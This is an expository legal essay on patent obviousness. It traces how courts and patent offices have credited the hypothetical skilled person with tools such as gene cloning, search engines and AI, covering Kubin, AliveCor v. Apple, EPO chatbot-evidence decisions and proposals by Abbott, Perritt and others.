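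Valiante had not published the sequence of the gene, or even of the protein. Kwan (2010) calls the cloning method "prophetic", a patent lawyer's term for an example that is described but has not been carried out. The judges were still satisfied that it would work, citing the "well-known and reliable nature of the cloning and sequencing techniques", and found the result "profoundly" predictable. A 1993 article supported them, as it reported cloning the mouse version of the gene in much the same way.

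Kubin and Goodwin had also weakened their own case by saying in their application that readers could obtain the DNA by "standard biochemical methods" and citing Sambrook's manual. This made it hard to argue later that the manual was of little help. Inventors often face this difficulty when a tool becomes routine, because the easiest way to explain an invention is to say that readers can make it by the usual methods.

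### Better tools or a different rule?

The dates suggest that much of the difference between the two rulings came from a change in the law, rather than from fourteen years of progress in the laboratory. Sambrook's manual came out in 1989, before Deuel applied for a patent, and examiners were already calling cloning routine by 1993.

The *Deuel* court relied on an old maxim that an invention is not obvious merely because it was obvious to try. *KSR* rejected the maxim in that form and named *Deuel* as a source of the error. In *Kubin*, the Federal Circuit then had to ask whether a researcher would have tried to clone the gene and reasonably expected to succeed, which made the quality of the tools central. It also rejected the argument that biotechnology was too unpredictable for *KSR* to apply. The court said it was returning to its reasoning in *O'Farrell*, a 1988 decision that held a genetic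 engineering invention obvious. Cloning techniques improved steadily in the two decades between *O'Farrell* and *Kubin*, while the rule on whether they mattered changed and then changed back.

One way to separate the two effects is to apply the old rule, from *Deuel*, to Kubin and Goodwin's case. They would have had a better chance under it, since Valiante disclosed a protein and a way to find its gene but no DNA sequence. A law firm's note on JD Supra describes the old rule as protecting a new gene even if a skilled person could reasonably have expected to clone it. But Kubin and Goodwin might still have lost, because *Deuel* allowed an examiner to rely on a known molecule of similar structure, and the 1993 article had already described the mouse version of the gene.

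How Deuel would have fared under *Kubin* is also uncertain. The board had found a reasonable expectation of success, but on thinner evidence than Valiante provided. Maniatis's manual did not explain how to choose the right tissue library or design the probe. Bohlen had also suggested that the protein was specific to the brain, which gave researchers little reason to look in a placenta. The examiner might have filled some of these gaps with the manual's 1989 edition, but nothing in the case matched Valiante's antibody and step-by-step protocol.

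Better tools probably made it easier to decide against Kubin, but they could matter so much only because the rule had changed. Gene cloning therefore doesn't clearly show that the skilled person automatically keeps pace with technology. Examiners recognized the tools early, but an appeal court then kept them out of the comparison for more than a decade.

### Ordinary or best available tools?

The English Court of Appeal took a more generous view of equipment in 1989, when it considered Genentech's patent on using genetic engineering to make t-PA, a protein that dissolves blood clots. The skilled person in that case was a research team, and the court credited the team with the "best available equipment" but only ordinary ability in a demanding field.

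Whether the skilled person is assumed to have ordinary equipment or the best available mainly affects when a new tool counts. Suppose a field has 1,000 laboratories and a manufacturer brings out a much better sequencing machine in 2000. Twenty laboratories buy it that year, and by 2006, 600 have one. A tribunal that assumes ordinary equipment would include the machine from around 2005 or 2006, while one that assumes the best available would include it from 2000. An invention from 2002 that is routine with the machine but very difficult without it would be patentable under the ordinary-equipment test and obvious under the best-available test.

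Under the "best available" rule, a tribunal can consult a manufacturer's catalog instead of surveying a profession, but it still has to decide what "available" means. A machine might cost more than most laboratories spend in a year, be sold only to a few favored customers, or exist only as a prototype inside one company. The rule for ordinary tools largely avoids these questions, since a machine that few people can obtain will not become common. However, its result depends on whom the tribunal counts. If a sequencing machine is standard in large drug companies but rare in universities, it may be unclear whether it is an ordinary tool for the field as a whole.

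The purpose of patents does not clearly favor either rule. The public should not have to pay for something it would soon have had anyway, and twenty well-equipped laboratories may be enough to produce an invention without the promise of a patent. But if those laboratories are busy with other work, a patent may be needed to persuade one of the remaining 980 to attempt the invention without that equipment. I expect the choice of rule to matter most for powerful tools that spread slowly, and hardly at all for those that everyone buys within a year.

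American law leans toward giving the skilled person ordinary tools, because the statute uses the word "ordinary". Tribunals have only begun to work out what that implies for AI. Ni cites *AliveCor v. Apple* (2025) as an example of a skilled person with access to machine learning, and lists a person with the "best available model" among the reform proposals.

### Search engines and email

Courts have paid more attention to laboratory techniques than to general tools for finding information. Ryan Whalen argues in *Second-Order Obviousness* (2015) that information and communication technologies make inventions more obvious, and that courts neglect them when setting the level of skill. A chemist with a search engine can find a solution from another industry in an afternoon and write to the person who devised it. Ordinary chemists have therefore become better at inventing, even if their own field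 has no new instruments.

Courts might overlook this because the skilled person already knows all the relevant prior art, including what Simon calls hidden prior art, which an applicant could not have accessed when filing. A search engine therefore seems to add nothing. But obviousness may also depend on whether the skilled person would have looked outside their field or had a reason to combine two documents, and search tools affect both. Perritt (2026) makes this point about AI, which can search distant fields and help articulate reasons for combining what it finds.

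Whalen's argument is therefore strongest for inventions that combine ideas from different trades. Even there it is limited, because being able to find a document in seconds does not give anyone a reason to look for it. A court that took search engines into account would still have to decide which searches an ordinary chemist would have run.

### How quickly does the standard catch up?

The cloning cases show roughly how long courts can take to accept that a new tool has raised the skilled person's level. While Deuel's appeal was pending, his lawyer told the trade publication BioWorld that the patent office considered gene probes so sophisticated that knowing part of a protein's sequence made the gene obvious. The Federal Circuit accepted something close to that view in 2009, more than fifteen years after the patent office's board had adopted it. Courts may recognize the effect of other tools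 sooner, particularly where no precedent prevents it.

Some delay is inevitable, because a court can rule only when someone brings a dispute, and then only on the level of skill at a past date. By the time it rules, the field may be using different instruments. The delay is not much of a problem for patent cases, which are supposed to be about the past, but it means the latest ruling is usually an outdated description of what practitioners can do now.

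Each decision also answers only a narrow question. *Kubin* established that cloning a gene was routine given a known protein, a suitable antibody and clear instructions. It did not settle how predictable it would be to find a gene without them, let alone to design a new protein. The Federal Circuit quoted an earlier warning that its role was to apply section 103 to the facts in dispute, not to make rules for unforeseeable cases. The patent office can spread the lessons of individual rulings through its guidance, but that takes time too. It issued guidelines on *KSR* in 2007 and updated them in September 2010 (Federal Register, 2010). In the update, it repeated that obviousness depends on the facts of each case.

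People who must act before a tribunal rules have to guess how it will describe their field. Biotechnology companies had relied on the *Deuel* rule for more than thirteen years, according to the note on JD Supra. Kubin and Goodwin applied for their patent while that rule was still in force and lost under the one that replaced it.

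## Have patent offices and courts given the skilled person AI tools?

As of December 2026, no court or patent office in a major jurisdiction appears to have ruled that the skilled person uses AI to solve technical problems. The US patent office asked the public about the idea in 2024 but has not given its own answer. In 2025 a US appeal court found it obvious to use machine learning in a heart monitor, and at least one scholar reads this as a decision about the skilled person's tools. European appeal boards have refused to treat a chatbot's answers as those of a skilled person, but they have not decided whether a skilled person might consult a chatbot.

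### The 2024 request for comments

The US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) began collecting opinions on AI in 2019 and summarized them in its *Request for Comments Regarding the Impact of the Proliferation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Some early commenters thought AI could not affect the skilled person because a machine is not a "person". This seems mistaken, since a human can use a machine. Others expected the level of skill to rise once conventional AI systems were widely available, as it had with earlier technologies. At a public meeting in 2022, one panelist suggested raising the level, particularly where using AI was common practice.

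More radical proposals came in 2023, in response to the office's separate question of whether people who use AI still count as inventors. Some respondents wanted the office to treat AI's contribution to an invention as obvious, either always or as a presumption the applicant could rebut. They included the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which commented jointly with the Public Innovation Project. AUTM, an association of university technology managers, disagreed, arguing that using AI should not make an invention any more likely to be obvious.

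Treating AI's contribution as obvious is different from raising the level of skill. Under section 103, patentability does not depend on how the inventor reached the invention. If AI contributions were automatically obvious, however, a molecule that would be patentable if a chemist thought of it could be unpatentable because a model proposed it. A higher level of skill would apply equally to both applications, even if the chemist used no AI.

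The request itself, published on April 30, 2024, contained fifteen questions, according to WilmerHale's *USPTO Requests Comments Regarding Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Prior Art* (2024). The office stressed that it had taken no position on any of them. On the skilled person, it asked, among other things:

- whether the "person" must be human, and how AI tools affect the level of skill
- how to determine which AI tools are in common use in a field, and whether to presume that the skilled person knows and uses them
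- whether distant prior art becomes relevant because AI can search across fields
- how to judge a reasonable expectation of success when an AI system can give different answers to the same question
- how the recency of a model's training data affects a judgment about an earlier date

Suppose a company applies for a patent in March 2022, and an examiner takes up the case in 2024. The examiner describes the technical problem to a new AI model, which proposes the company's solution. The solution may have been obvious in 2022, or the model may have learned it from articles about the application or from the application itself, which patent offices normally publish after eighteen months. An examiner can at least try to ignore what happened after the filing date, but nobody can reliably remove two years of knowledge from a trained model, so its answer may contain hindsight that the examiner cannot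 detect.

### What the respondents wanted

The Intellectual Property Owners Association (IPO), a trade group with directors from companies such as Apple, Google, Pfizer and Amgen, thought existing law could handle AI's effect on the skilled person. In its *Comments regarding the impact of the proliferation of artificial intelligence* (2024), the IPO accepted that AI might raise the level of skill. An AI tool could count if people in the field had access to it and used it frequently when the applicant filed. Tribunals would decide this case by case, much as they do for laboratory techniques.

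Under IPO's conditions, the model must have been available before the filing date, and its training data and any information it takes in to produce a particular answer must also come from before that date. The availability condition largely ensures that the training data is old enough, because a version released in 2021 cannot have learned from documents written in 2022. A model that has been updated since 2021 would not qualify just because the company offered one with the same name that year. The condition on what the model takes in matters for systems that search the web, since an old model with a live connection could still find the patent in dispute.

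This rule would work only if someone had kept the old version. *Generative AI and the Problem-Solution Approach*, by Gierse, Buchheim and two other German patent attorneys, points out that anyone can download and archive openly released models. Its example is Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023 and which a tribunal could still run to assess a later application. A model offered only through a company's own servers is harder to preserve, because the company can withdraw it.

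Even with an archived model, the question put to it would depend on hindsight. The European Patent Office defines the technical problem by comparing the invention with the closest prior art, so it must know the invention first. As Gierse and colleagues note, the old model would then face a question that could not have existed in that form on the relevant date. Finding the right question can be much of the difficulty of inventing. For example, a lamp designer who asks a chatbot how to stop passing headlights from switching off a bicycle lamp has already worked out that the headlights are the cause.

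IPO said that AI, like search engines, makes distant prior art easier to find but gives the skilled person no reason to look for it. The association also insisted that the test is whether an invention would be obvious to the human mind of someone with ordinary skill and creativity, rather than to a genius or an expert. It is not clear how this fits with letting AI count as a tool. If a common AI system proposes the invention and an ordinary engineer merely sees that it would work, the invention could be considered obvious to the engineer or only to the system.

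Two letters from the drug industry were more hostile. According to Ni, Amgen argued that a person with access to AI has extraordinary rather than ordinary skill. PhRMA, the main American association of drug makers, called the use of AI in drug discovery recent and highly experimental. It also wanted the office to recognize that some areas of technology had adopted AI more than others.

PhRMA's argument would no longer apply to drug chemists if most of them came to rely on AI. Amgen's argument apparently would still apply, which is hard to reconcile with *Kubin*, the 2009 cloning case, where sequencing counted as ordinary skill even though no chemist can read DNA unaided. Ni also rejects the idea that limited adoption should keep AI out of the comparison in principle.

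CCIA, which had been on the other side in 2023, told the office in its *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the effects would vary by field and change over time. The division partly reflects commercial interests. Drug companies rely heavily on their own patents and benefit when the skilled person is assumed to have modest abilities, whereas computer companies often have to defend against other people's patents. IPO has both kinds of members, which may be why its letter stayed so close to existing law.

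AI can generate millions of technical documents, and if these count as prior art, the law presumes that the skilled person knows every relevant one. A skilled person with no AI tools could then become far more knowledgeable because of text that someone else had generated with AI. The office also wondered whether this presumption made sense for text that no human had ever reviewed. IPO replied that many such documents would not be publicly accessible in the legal sense, since a diligent researcher would not expect to find anything pertinent in a huge collection of mostly useless text.

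### What the patent office has done since

The office held a public listening session on the request in July 2024, and the comment period closed a few days later. As of late April 2026, the USPTO's list of AI notices contained no follow-up on the skilled person, and none seems to have appeared since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2024, updated January 2026), the guidance that the office issued in 2024 and 2025 instead covers who counts as the inventor when AI helped and which AI technologies are eligible for patents.

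The guidance on inventors may still matter for obviousness. The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) compares AI systems to laboratory equipment, computer software and research databases to explain why a human who uses AI can be the sole inventor. Tribunals already let routine laboratory equipment raise the level of skill, so if AI counts as equipment for the inventor, it should presumably count as equipment for the skilled person too. The office did not draw this inference, and the skilled person would not necessarily have the same equipment as the inventor, who may use any tool, including a secret one, because the skilled person has only what is ordinary in the field.

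Under the guidance, someone also counts as an inventor only if their idea is so clearly defined that a person of ordinary skill could carry it out without extensive research or experimentation. If ordinary skill came to include using AI, a less clearly defined idea might be enough, although a general goal or research plan would still fall short. Giving the skilled person AI could therefore make it easier to qualify as an inventor, while also making patents harder to get.

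The clearest account of current practice comes from a public webinar that the USPTO held on April 29, 2026. Mike Messinger, a patent lawyer, reported the same day in *USPTO PHOSITA Still Not a Person with an All-Knowing AI Tool* that, according to officials, the office is introducing a generative AI tool to help examiners analyze applications, including for obviousness. When the office commissions such tools, it requires them to use a conventional skilled person as the standard, not one equipped with a wide-ranging AI tool. The officials added that they were still monitoring the case law.

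So an AI system now helps to apply a test in which the imaginary engineer has no such system. This is fairly consistent, because examiners use the tool to compare an application with the prior art, and the skilled person by definition already knows all the relevant prior art. The same reasoning applies to a pilot program that, since October 2025, has given applicants AI-generated search results before an examiner looks at their case. Better searching may lead to more rejections, because examiners find documents they would once have missed, but it does not change what the skilled person can do.

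Answers at a webinar are not a rule, and even a formal notice would have limited effect. IPWatchdog's *The USPTO's AI Agenda* (2026) points out that the inventorship guidance binds examiners but not the office's appeal board or the courts. Guidance on the skilled person would presumably have the same limit. A company could obtain a patent from an examiner who assumed the skilled person had no AI tools, then lose it years later because a judge assumed otherwise.

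### *AliveCor v. Apple*

The closest an American court has come to this question is the Federal Circuit's decision in *AliveCor, Inc. v. Apple Inc.* (March 7, 2025). AliveCor owned three patents on detecting arrhythmia, an irregular heartbeat. In the patents' main example, a smartwatch shines light into the skin to track the wearer's blood flow, which gives their heart rate. If software finds an irregularity, it tells the wearer to record an electrocardiogram (ECG), which measures the heart's electrical activity and allows a diagnosis.

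Some of the claims added machine learning, in which software learns patterns from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. One took the basic method and added only "using a machine learning algorithm" to determine whether the user had an arrhythmia. No claim required a particular algorithm, and the patents mentioned options ranging from simple sorting to neural networks.

Apple challenged the patents before the Patent Trial and Appeal Board, the part of the patent office that reviews granted patents. It started from an earlier patent application by Shmueli for a wrist-worn monitor that already had both sensors and called for an ECG when the light sensor detected an irregularity. Apple combined this with a 1997 paper by Hu and others, which described a program that classified heartbeats in ECG recordings by joining a model tuned to a large database of patients with one tuned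 to the individual. It also cited a 2012 paper by Li and Clifford, which used machine learning to reduce false alarms in intensive care, drawing on up to 114 features of signals that included ECG and light-sensor data.

AliveCor objected that Hu had applied machine learning to ECG data, while its own claims applied it to other signals too. The board did not think this difference would have deterred a skilled person, given the likely gain in accuracy. It also found that people in the field were interested in adapting machine learning to biomedical uses and had already done so successfully. The Federal Circuit upheld the decision. Citing *KSR*, it said that the skilled person could apply what the papers taught beyond the exact uses they described. AliveCor had claimed machine learning in general terms, so Apple only had to show that using it in general was obvious.

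AliveCor also argued that Apple's expert, Dr. Bernard Chaitman, knew too little about machine learning to say what a skilled person would have done. He had long experience with tools for detecting heart conditions but none with complex algorithms. The court accepted the board's view that his experience was enough for such broad claims, and that the skilled person did not need more advanced expertise in computing.

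### Was machine learning a component or a tool?

Ni reads *AliveCor* as explicitly endorsing a skilled person with access to machine learning algorithms. On this reading, a skilled person in the drug industry could arguably use any published algorithm, whatever its original purpose, and modify it or apply it to new kinds of data.

The opinion does not go that far. In AliveCor's patents, machine learning was a component of the invention, like the light sensor in the bicycle lamp. The skilled person had to know about it and have a reason to include it. Neither the board nor the court considered whether the skilled person would have used machine learning to invent the monitor. A drug patent usually raises the latter question, because it claims a molecule and not the AI system that helped to find it.

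The same program can be a component of an invention or a research tool used to make one. A designer might build Hu's heartbeat classifier into a watch as a component. But a researcher could run the classifier on thousands of old recordings, notice a previously unknown warning sign just before certain attacks, and patent a simple device that detects the sign without machine learning. To find that device obvious, a tribunal would have to decide, with little help from *AliveCor*, whether ordinary researchers had such classifiers, would have run them on those recordings, and would have recognized the sign.

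The court also reviewed the board's factual findings only for "substantial evidence", meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate. It made no finding of its own that heart-monitor designers were comfortable with machine learning, or that chemists or engineers in general are. The papers in the case were from 1997 and 2012, long before anyone could ask a chatbot to suggest an invention.

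Ni's reading has some support. A person who can add machine learning to a heart monitor must be able to use it to some extent, and a later tribunal could cite *AliveCor* as evidence that this ability was ordinary in the field. Ni also notes that the board had described the skilled person as a possible member of a team that included computer scientists. But *Kubin*, which Ni also relies on, is a better precedent for giving the skilled person AI as a tool, because cloning there was a way to obtain the claimed DNA and not part of the claim.

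### The parallel trade case

A judge at the International Trade Commission, a federal agency that can block imports of infringing products, had already reached the opposite result on several claims of the same patents. AliveCor complained to the commission in April 2021. In June 2022, while Apple's challenge was still before the board, the judge rejected Apple's argument that those claims were obvious.

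According to the Federal Circuit, the trade judge thought Apple had made a "strong" initial case based on the prior art, but AliveCor overcame it with secondary considerations. The judge found the amount and nature of the industry's praise unusual, especially because some of it appeared in a respected medical journal. Sales figures and testimony from AliveCor's chief financial officer provided some evidence of commercial success. The judge also considered evidence of copying, though it was "not especially impressive".

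The board never weighed this evidence. Apple had produced confidential documents in the trade case, and when AliveCor asked to use them before the board, Apple replied that this would violate the commission's protective order. AliveCor did not ask the commission for permission or tell the board about the dispute. It also did not point the board to the trade judge's public decision, which had been available for nearly three months before the board's hearing. AliveCor argued on appeal that Apple should have handed over the documents, but the Federal Circuit ruled that AliveCor had forfeited the argument by not raising it earlier.

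One tribunal had evidence that the other lacked, so the two results do not prove that competent tribunals disagree on identical facts. It is hard to know what the board would have done with that evidence. In two later decisions on related patents, the board found that secondary considerations did not outweigh the case for obviousness.

With secondary considerations, a tribunal would not have to imagine an engineer with a chatbot, but such evidence can mislead when tools are changing quickly. If a hundred chemists failed to solve a problem before a new AI system came out, and the next one solved it in a morning with the system's help, the earlier failures show little about what was obvious once the system was available.

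### The European Patent Office

In Europe, the subject first came up because litigants began to submit chatbot conversations as evidence. In T 1193/23, the textile machinery makers Rieter and Saurer disputed a patent on safely starting and stopping part of a yarn-spinning machine. One side relied on ChatGPT's answers to show how a skilled person would understand the wording of a claim. In April 2025, an appeal board at the European Patent Office dismissed the answers as irrelevant and revoked the patent. Hogan Lovells' *ChatGPT is not a proxy for the skilled person* recounts the background to the case.

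GJE's *AI chatbot output as evidence at the EPO* sets out the reasoning, which was similar in another case, T 0206/22. Unlike the skilled person, a chatbot is not a specialist in a well-defined field. Its answers may draw on documents from after the relevant date. Users do not know what data the developer trained it on, and a small change in the question can change the answer. In T 0535/21, a party offered an answer from Microsoft Copilot about whether microcontrollers are more secure than microprocessors. The board thought the answer might well be correct but wanted independent sources, and noted the chatbot's own warning that it could be wrong.

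Human experts share some of these faults, since they also know what happened after the filing date and their answers depend on what the lawyers ask. But an expert can explain under questioning which book or experience an opinion rests on, and a tribunal can then check it. An archived model would resolve the objection about dates, as Gierse and colleagues argue, but not the others. Such models also give different answers to the same question. If a model produced the claimed solution in three runs out of fifty, the tribunal would have to decide whether that made the solution obvious, and no rule sets how many runs are enough.

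These decisions concern whether a chatbot's answers can be evidence of what the skilled person would think, and they leave open whether the skilled person would use a chatbot. Gierse and colleagues described the prevailing view on that question in fall 2025 as "not yet", at least for the routine use of generative AI. Under the office's guidelines, the skilled person's knowledge and tools change over time, so a tribunal could reach a different answer without any change in the law. It would need evidence that practitioners in the field normally used generative AI, for instance from textbooks, industry standards or expert testimony.

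In January 2026, a judge at the European Patent Office said that AI was forcing a reassessment of the skilled person and that the obviousness threshold might need to change as the technology spread (Clarke-Williams, 2026, *European Patent Office judge says AI could force change in obviousness threshold*). The comment was not part of a ruling and binds nobody, but it shows that at least one of the people who would decide whether to change the threshold considers the question open.

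The nearest thing to a ruling on this question in 2026 came on February 5 in the European Patent Office's *T 0528/25*, a case about who could be named as an inventor. Stephen Thaler had applied for a patent on a food container and stated that DABUS, an AI system he owns, had conceived it. The appeal board ruled against him because his forms contradicted each other about whether he or the machine was the inventor. In its reasons, the board also remarked that an invention developed using AI may involve an inventive step, provided that it was not obvious to a skilled person. That is inconsistent with treating AI's contribution as automatically obvious, which some American respondents had proposed in 2023. But the board did not discuss what tools the skilled person has.

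Practitioners have had to advise clients without a ruling. In August 2026 the patent firm Carpmaels & Ransford considered it unclear whether AI had become a routine tool in biotechnology and pharmaceuticals. Its *AI and inventive step* (2026) applies the European could/would distinction to AI. A challenger would have to show that the skilled person would have used AI and then chosen the claimed solution, not just that they could have. If a model lists 500 promising molecules and the patent covers number 340, the skilled person could have made that molecule but might never have got that far down the list.

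The skilled person would also need some confidence that the suggestion would work. The firm expects tribunals to treat an AI prediction much like any other computer prediction, as useful but probably not decisive without laboratory results. A weaker prediction might be enough where testing is easy, because under European law it is sometimes obvious simply to try something and see whether it works.

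Carpmaels & Ransford also suggests that applicants may benefit from using in-house AI tools that are not routinely available to the skilled person. Ni sees a danger in this, because drug companies keep their best models and data confidential and the skilled person has only weaker public ones. An invention that a company's private system produces routinely could then look surprising enough to deserve a patent.

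## How could AI be built into the skilled person, and where would that lead?

Legal scholars have gone further than tribunals and suggested several ways to give the skilled person AI. In *Everything Is Obvious* (2019), Abbott made the first full case for doing so and predicted that a skilled person with ever better AI would eventually find every invention obvious. Most later proposals try to bring AI into the test without making every invention obvious.

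### Abbott's argument

Abbott starts from existing law, under which the skilled person represents the average worker in a field. The level of skill should therefore change when average workers do. He calls a machine inventive if its contribution would make a human an inventor. Once the average worker routinely uses such a machine, inventing becomes ordinary work. If the legal standard were still a worker without one, everybody in the field could patent their daily output.

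At first AI only assists researchers, and the skilled person becomes a person using AI. Using AI also widens the prior art that counts. Tribunals normally credit the skilled person only with knowledge that comes from the inventor's own field or is reasonably relevant to the same problem, since nobody can keep up with every field. AI is less limited in this way, so Abbott (2019) told the US patent office in *Request for Comments on Patenting Artificial Intelligence Inventions* that the restriction should eventually disappear.

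Once using an inventive machine becomes standard in a field, the machine replaces the skilled person. Abbott expects the same results if tribunals instead imagine a skilled person using the machine, but he prefers the machine alone because it now does the inventive work.

As the machines keep improving, more inventions become obvious to the standard machine, until perhaps none can be patented. Abbott writes in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), "To a superintelligent AI, everything will be obvious." He does not see this as a disaster, because once average workers can invent routinely, the public may no longer need patents to encourage invention.

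A tribunal applying this standard would find out how widely a field uses inventive machines, choose the machine that best represents the average worker, and decide what would be obvious to that machine. People can hardly imagine what is obvious to a machine, so Abbott suggests testing whether the standard machine could reproduce the invention easily enough. If it could, the invention would be obvious.

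Written Description's *We Robot Comments on Ryan Abbott's Everything is Obvious* (2018), a patent law blog's critique of a draft, doubted that this would make results more predictable. Someone would have to choose the machine, the prior art to give it and a time limit, such as 24 hours, and decide how to describe the problem.

Abbott also acknowledges that few machines fit the description of the skilled person, who is supposed to be competent but not inventive. A spreadsheet has almost no creativity. IBM's Watson comes closer when it matches a cancer patient's mutations to known treatments. But if researchers gave Watson unpublished data on how patients responded to drugs, it might discover a new use for one of the drugs, a kind of finding that has traditionally earned a patent. The same system can therefore be merely skilled or inventive, depending on the problem and the data.

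### What the argument depends on

Abbott's conclusion needs four premises:

- The level of skill should follow what average workers can do with their usual tools.
- Machines can invent.
- Inventive machines will become the standard means of research.
- The commonly used machines will improve until no invention is beyond them.

The premise about average workers is a legal judgment, so evidence about AI cannot confirm or refute it. The other three premises are factual, and evidence from 2026 is relevant to each, though to different degrees.

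Abbott argued that machines can invent, citing a 1998 patent on an invention by a neural network called the Creativity Machine and an antenna that a computer program designed for a 2006 NASA mission. Ni, writing in spring 2026, describes AI models that design new molecules and predict how safe and effective they will be, but still considers fully automated inventive machines a distant prospect. Ni's judgment is about drug research, where a promising molecule must go through years of testing, and it may not hold in fields where software can check a result within seconds.

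The evidence on adoption is weaker. Ni cites a count of more than 900 partnerships between 91 large drug companies and AI firms. These deals show that the industry is interested in AI, but not how ordinary chemists work day to day. In August 2026 Carpmaels & Ransford still found it unclear whether AI was routine in the industry. Patents also provide little evidence. Ni reports a 2025 finding by Arti Rai that only a fairly small number of patents held by AI-focused drug companies mention using AI. Abbott foresaw this problem and wanted applicants to disclose when a machine had contributed to the conception of an invention. In May 2024 the patent office's director, Kathi Vidal, said the office was not introducing any such new requirement.

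Abbott expected artificial general intelligence in perhaps twenty-five years, with superintelligence to follow. If OpenAI's president was right that Astra could already qualify as AGI, Abbott's estimate for AGI was far too late. However, his test is based on a field's standard approach, which can lag well behind the best model on sale.

Even very rapid improvement would not be enough to make everything obvious. Abbott's comparator is the commonly used machine, and a few companies may always have better ones. Their inventions could surprise the common machine, much as a gifted engineer's ideas surprise an ordinary engineer. Abbott allows for this. Under his standard, patents would remain possible for people with unusual insights, for developers whose AI outperforms the standard kind, and, most likely, for those with specialized data that nobody else can see. Everything becomes obvious only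 if common machines get so good that better machines or private data add nothing. That is a much stronger assumption than continued progress. (A rising comparator would also have a different effect in a superintelligence ban, where it would make fewer systems illegal.)

### Can a flash of insight save patents?

*Flash of Inspiration* (Perritt, 2026) responds to the fear that generative AI will make everything obvious, a possibility Perritt had raised in an earlier article. Perritt, a law professor with fifteen patents, accepts that AI may become part of the skilled person, or even replace that person with a "CHOSITA", a computer having ordinary skill in the art. But he distinguishes the methodical experiments of Thomas Edison and his engineers from the sudden flash in which Nikola Tesla thought of his AC motor.

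Perritt argues that AI is good at Edison's method because it can experiment endlessly and predict the results of combining known parts, so inventions made this way will become harder to patent. He argues that AI cannot have flashes of insight, because these go beyond the patterns in its training data, and that inventions that come from them will therefore stay non-obvious. He advises patent lawyers to identify the parts of an invention that came from such a flash and write the claims around them.

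This is hard to reconcile with section 103, which disregards how an inventor reached the invention, and with Congress's rejection of the "flash of creative genius" test in 1952. Abbott recalls that the test forced judges to make subjective decisions about an inventor's state of mind, and that a national commission recommended in 1943 that they look at the contribution to the field instead. Perritt's version is milder, since he treats a flash as a sign that the result was unpredictable. But a tribunal would still have to decide whether the result was unpredictable, and the flash would add very little, because someone can have a sudden idea that any chatbot would have listed, or spend ten years on dull experiments and find something no model would have suggested.

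Perritt's claim about AI is also a risky basis for a legal rule. Human inventors work from what they have learned too, and a new combination of familiar ideas can surprise everyone. If a model produced even a few such combinations, tribunals could no longer assume that a surprising invention was beyond AI.

Perritt tested the AI model Claude on several obviousness questions, including William Shockley's ideas for the transistor, and rated its analyses as close to a patent examiner's. But Claude has learned from decades of writing about transistors, so its transistor analysis is weak evidence of what engineers could have predicted in the 1940s.

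### Six designs

Ni divides the proposals into three groups. The first, which includes Maurice Schellekens's proposal and Romm's *Putting the Person in PHOSITA* (2021), keeps the present test and relies on its flexibility. The second redefines the "person" or the "skill". Abbott proposes a machine, Dan Traficonte and Ben Armstrong a team with AI, Gurgula a person with the best available model, and Reinbold, in *Taking Artificial Intelligence Beyond the Turing Test*, a "person having ordinary skill in AI". The third would have tribunals rely mainly on other kinds of evidence.

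Ni's classification leaves out a proposal in *The Non-Obvious Razor & Generative AI* (Haque, Rose and DeSetto, 2024) to let examiners question a stored copy of a model from around the filing date.

| Proposal | The comparator | What the tribunal would do |
|---|---|---|
| Romm; Schellekens | a person with the field's normal tools | find out which AI tools were normal, then judge obviousness as it does now |
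| Traficonte and Armstrong | a team from several fields, with AI | decide which specialists would have worked together and what AI they had |
| Reinbold | an ordinary user of machine learning | ask whether that user would have chosen the same algorithm and data, and expected success |
| Gurgula | a person with the best available model | identify the best model of the time and decide what a skilled person could do with it |
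| Haque and colleagues | a person with an average model of the time | put simple questions to an archived copy |
| Abbott | the field's standard inventive machine | test whether the machine could easily reproduce the invention |

**Normal tools.** The proposal from Romm and Schellekens needs the least change. Ni reports that Romm's skilled person has the field's tools and "the good sense to use" them, while Schellekens expects the standard to rise automatically as better AI enters the normal toolkit. Courts eventually treated gene cloning in much the same way. Ni objects that this gives a tribunal no steps for working out what a person with AI can do. A judge could know that 80% of chemists use a certain model and still not know whether it would have led them to a particular molecule.

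Kenny Truong would help tribunals by requiring applicants to disclose their use of AI. But any details of a model that the patent office considered material to its decision would become public when it granted the patent, and companies would object to losing their secrets. Shlomit Yanisky-Ravid and Regina Jin propose another variant, in which the ordinary AI is an uncreative model already in the prior art. That would stop the standard from rising too far, but it is hard to reconcile with *KSR*, which gave the skilled person ordinary creativity.

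**A team with AI.** Traficonte and Armstrong developed their team mainly to reflect collaboration between fields, with AI as a possible later addition. Ni doubts that using a team would change many results, because tribunals can already give the skilled person a whole team's expertise, as the patent board did in *AliveCor*. Using a team could also raise the new and difficult question of how well the imaginary specialists communicate with each other.

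**A person skilled in AI.** Reinbold adapts a test that the Federal Circuit used for chemical compounds in *Altana Pharma v. Teva* (2009). The court asked whether a chemist would have picked a certain known compound as a starting point, had a reason to alter it, and reasonably expected success. Reinbold replaces the compound with an algorithm and a dataset. A tribunal would look at how much data the user chose, whether people had labeled it, and what the user was trying to achieve. The proposal covers only inventions in which a human largely controlled the process. For inventions that come mainly from the AI, the level of skill would depend on the AI itself.

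Ni mainly objects that this test judges the route to the invention, which section 103 requires tribunals to disregard. Reinbold's defenders could cite a 1968 ruling that a compound may be non-obvious if nobody knew an obvious way to make it, but making a compound is different from discovering it. A chemist may stumble on a molecule by a very unusual route even though any laboratory could have found and made it by the usual one. The test also fits the machine learning of 2020 better than today's general-purpose chatbots, whose users normally choose neither the algorithm nor the training data.

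Gurgula extends the English *Genentech* rule on the best available equipment to AI, so the skilled person would be assumed to use the best available model. Tribunals would then not need to work out what an average model is. But the rule conflicts with the word "ordinary" in the US statute, and Ni objects that judges would struggle to identify the best model of several years earlier, especially if there had been a breakthrough since. There may also be no single best model, because drug companies can use one to generate molecules and another to improve them. The rule would also disadvantage the owner of the leading model, because tribunals would tend to find that model's output obvious.

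Examiners usually consider an application two or three years after the filing date, so Haque and colleagues suggest ways to preserve older AI models. The patent office could build its own models and index them by month or even by day. It could instead store old versions of commercial models, or ask Congress to make developers do so. An examiner would then ask the stored model simple questions, as a curious engineer might have at the time.

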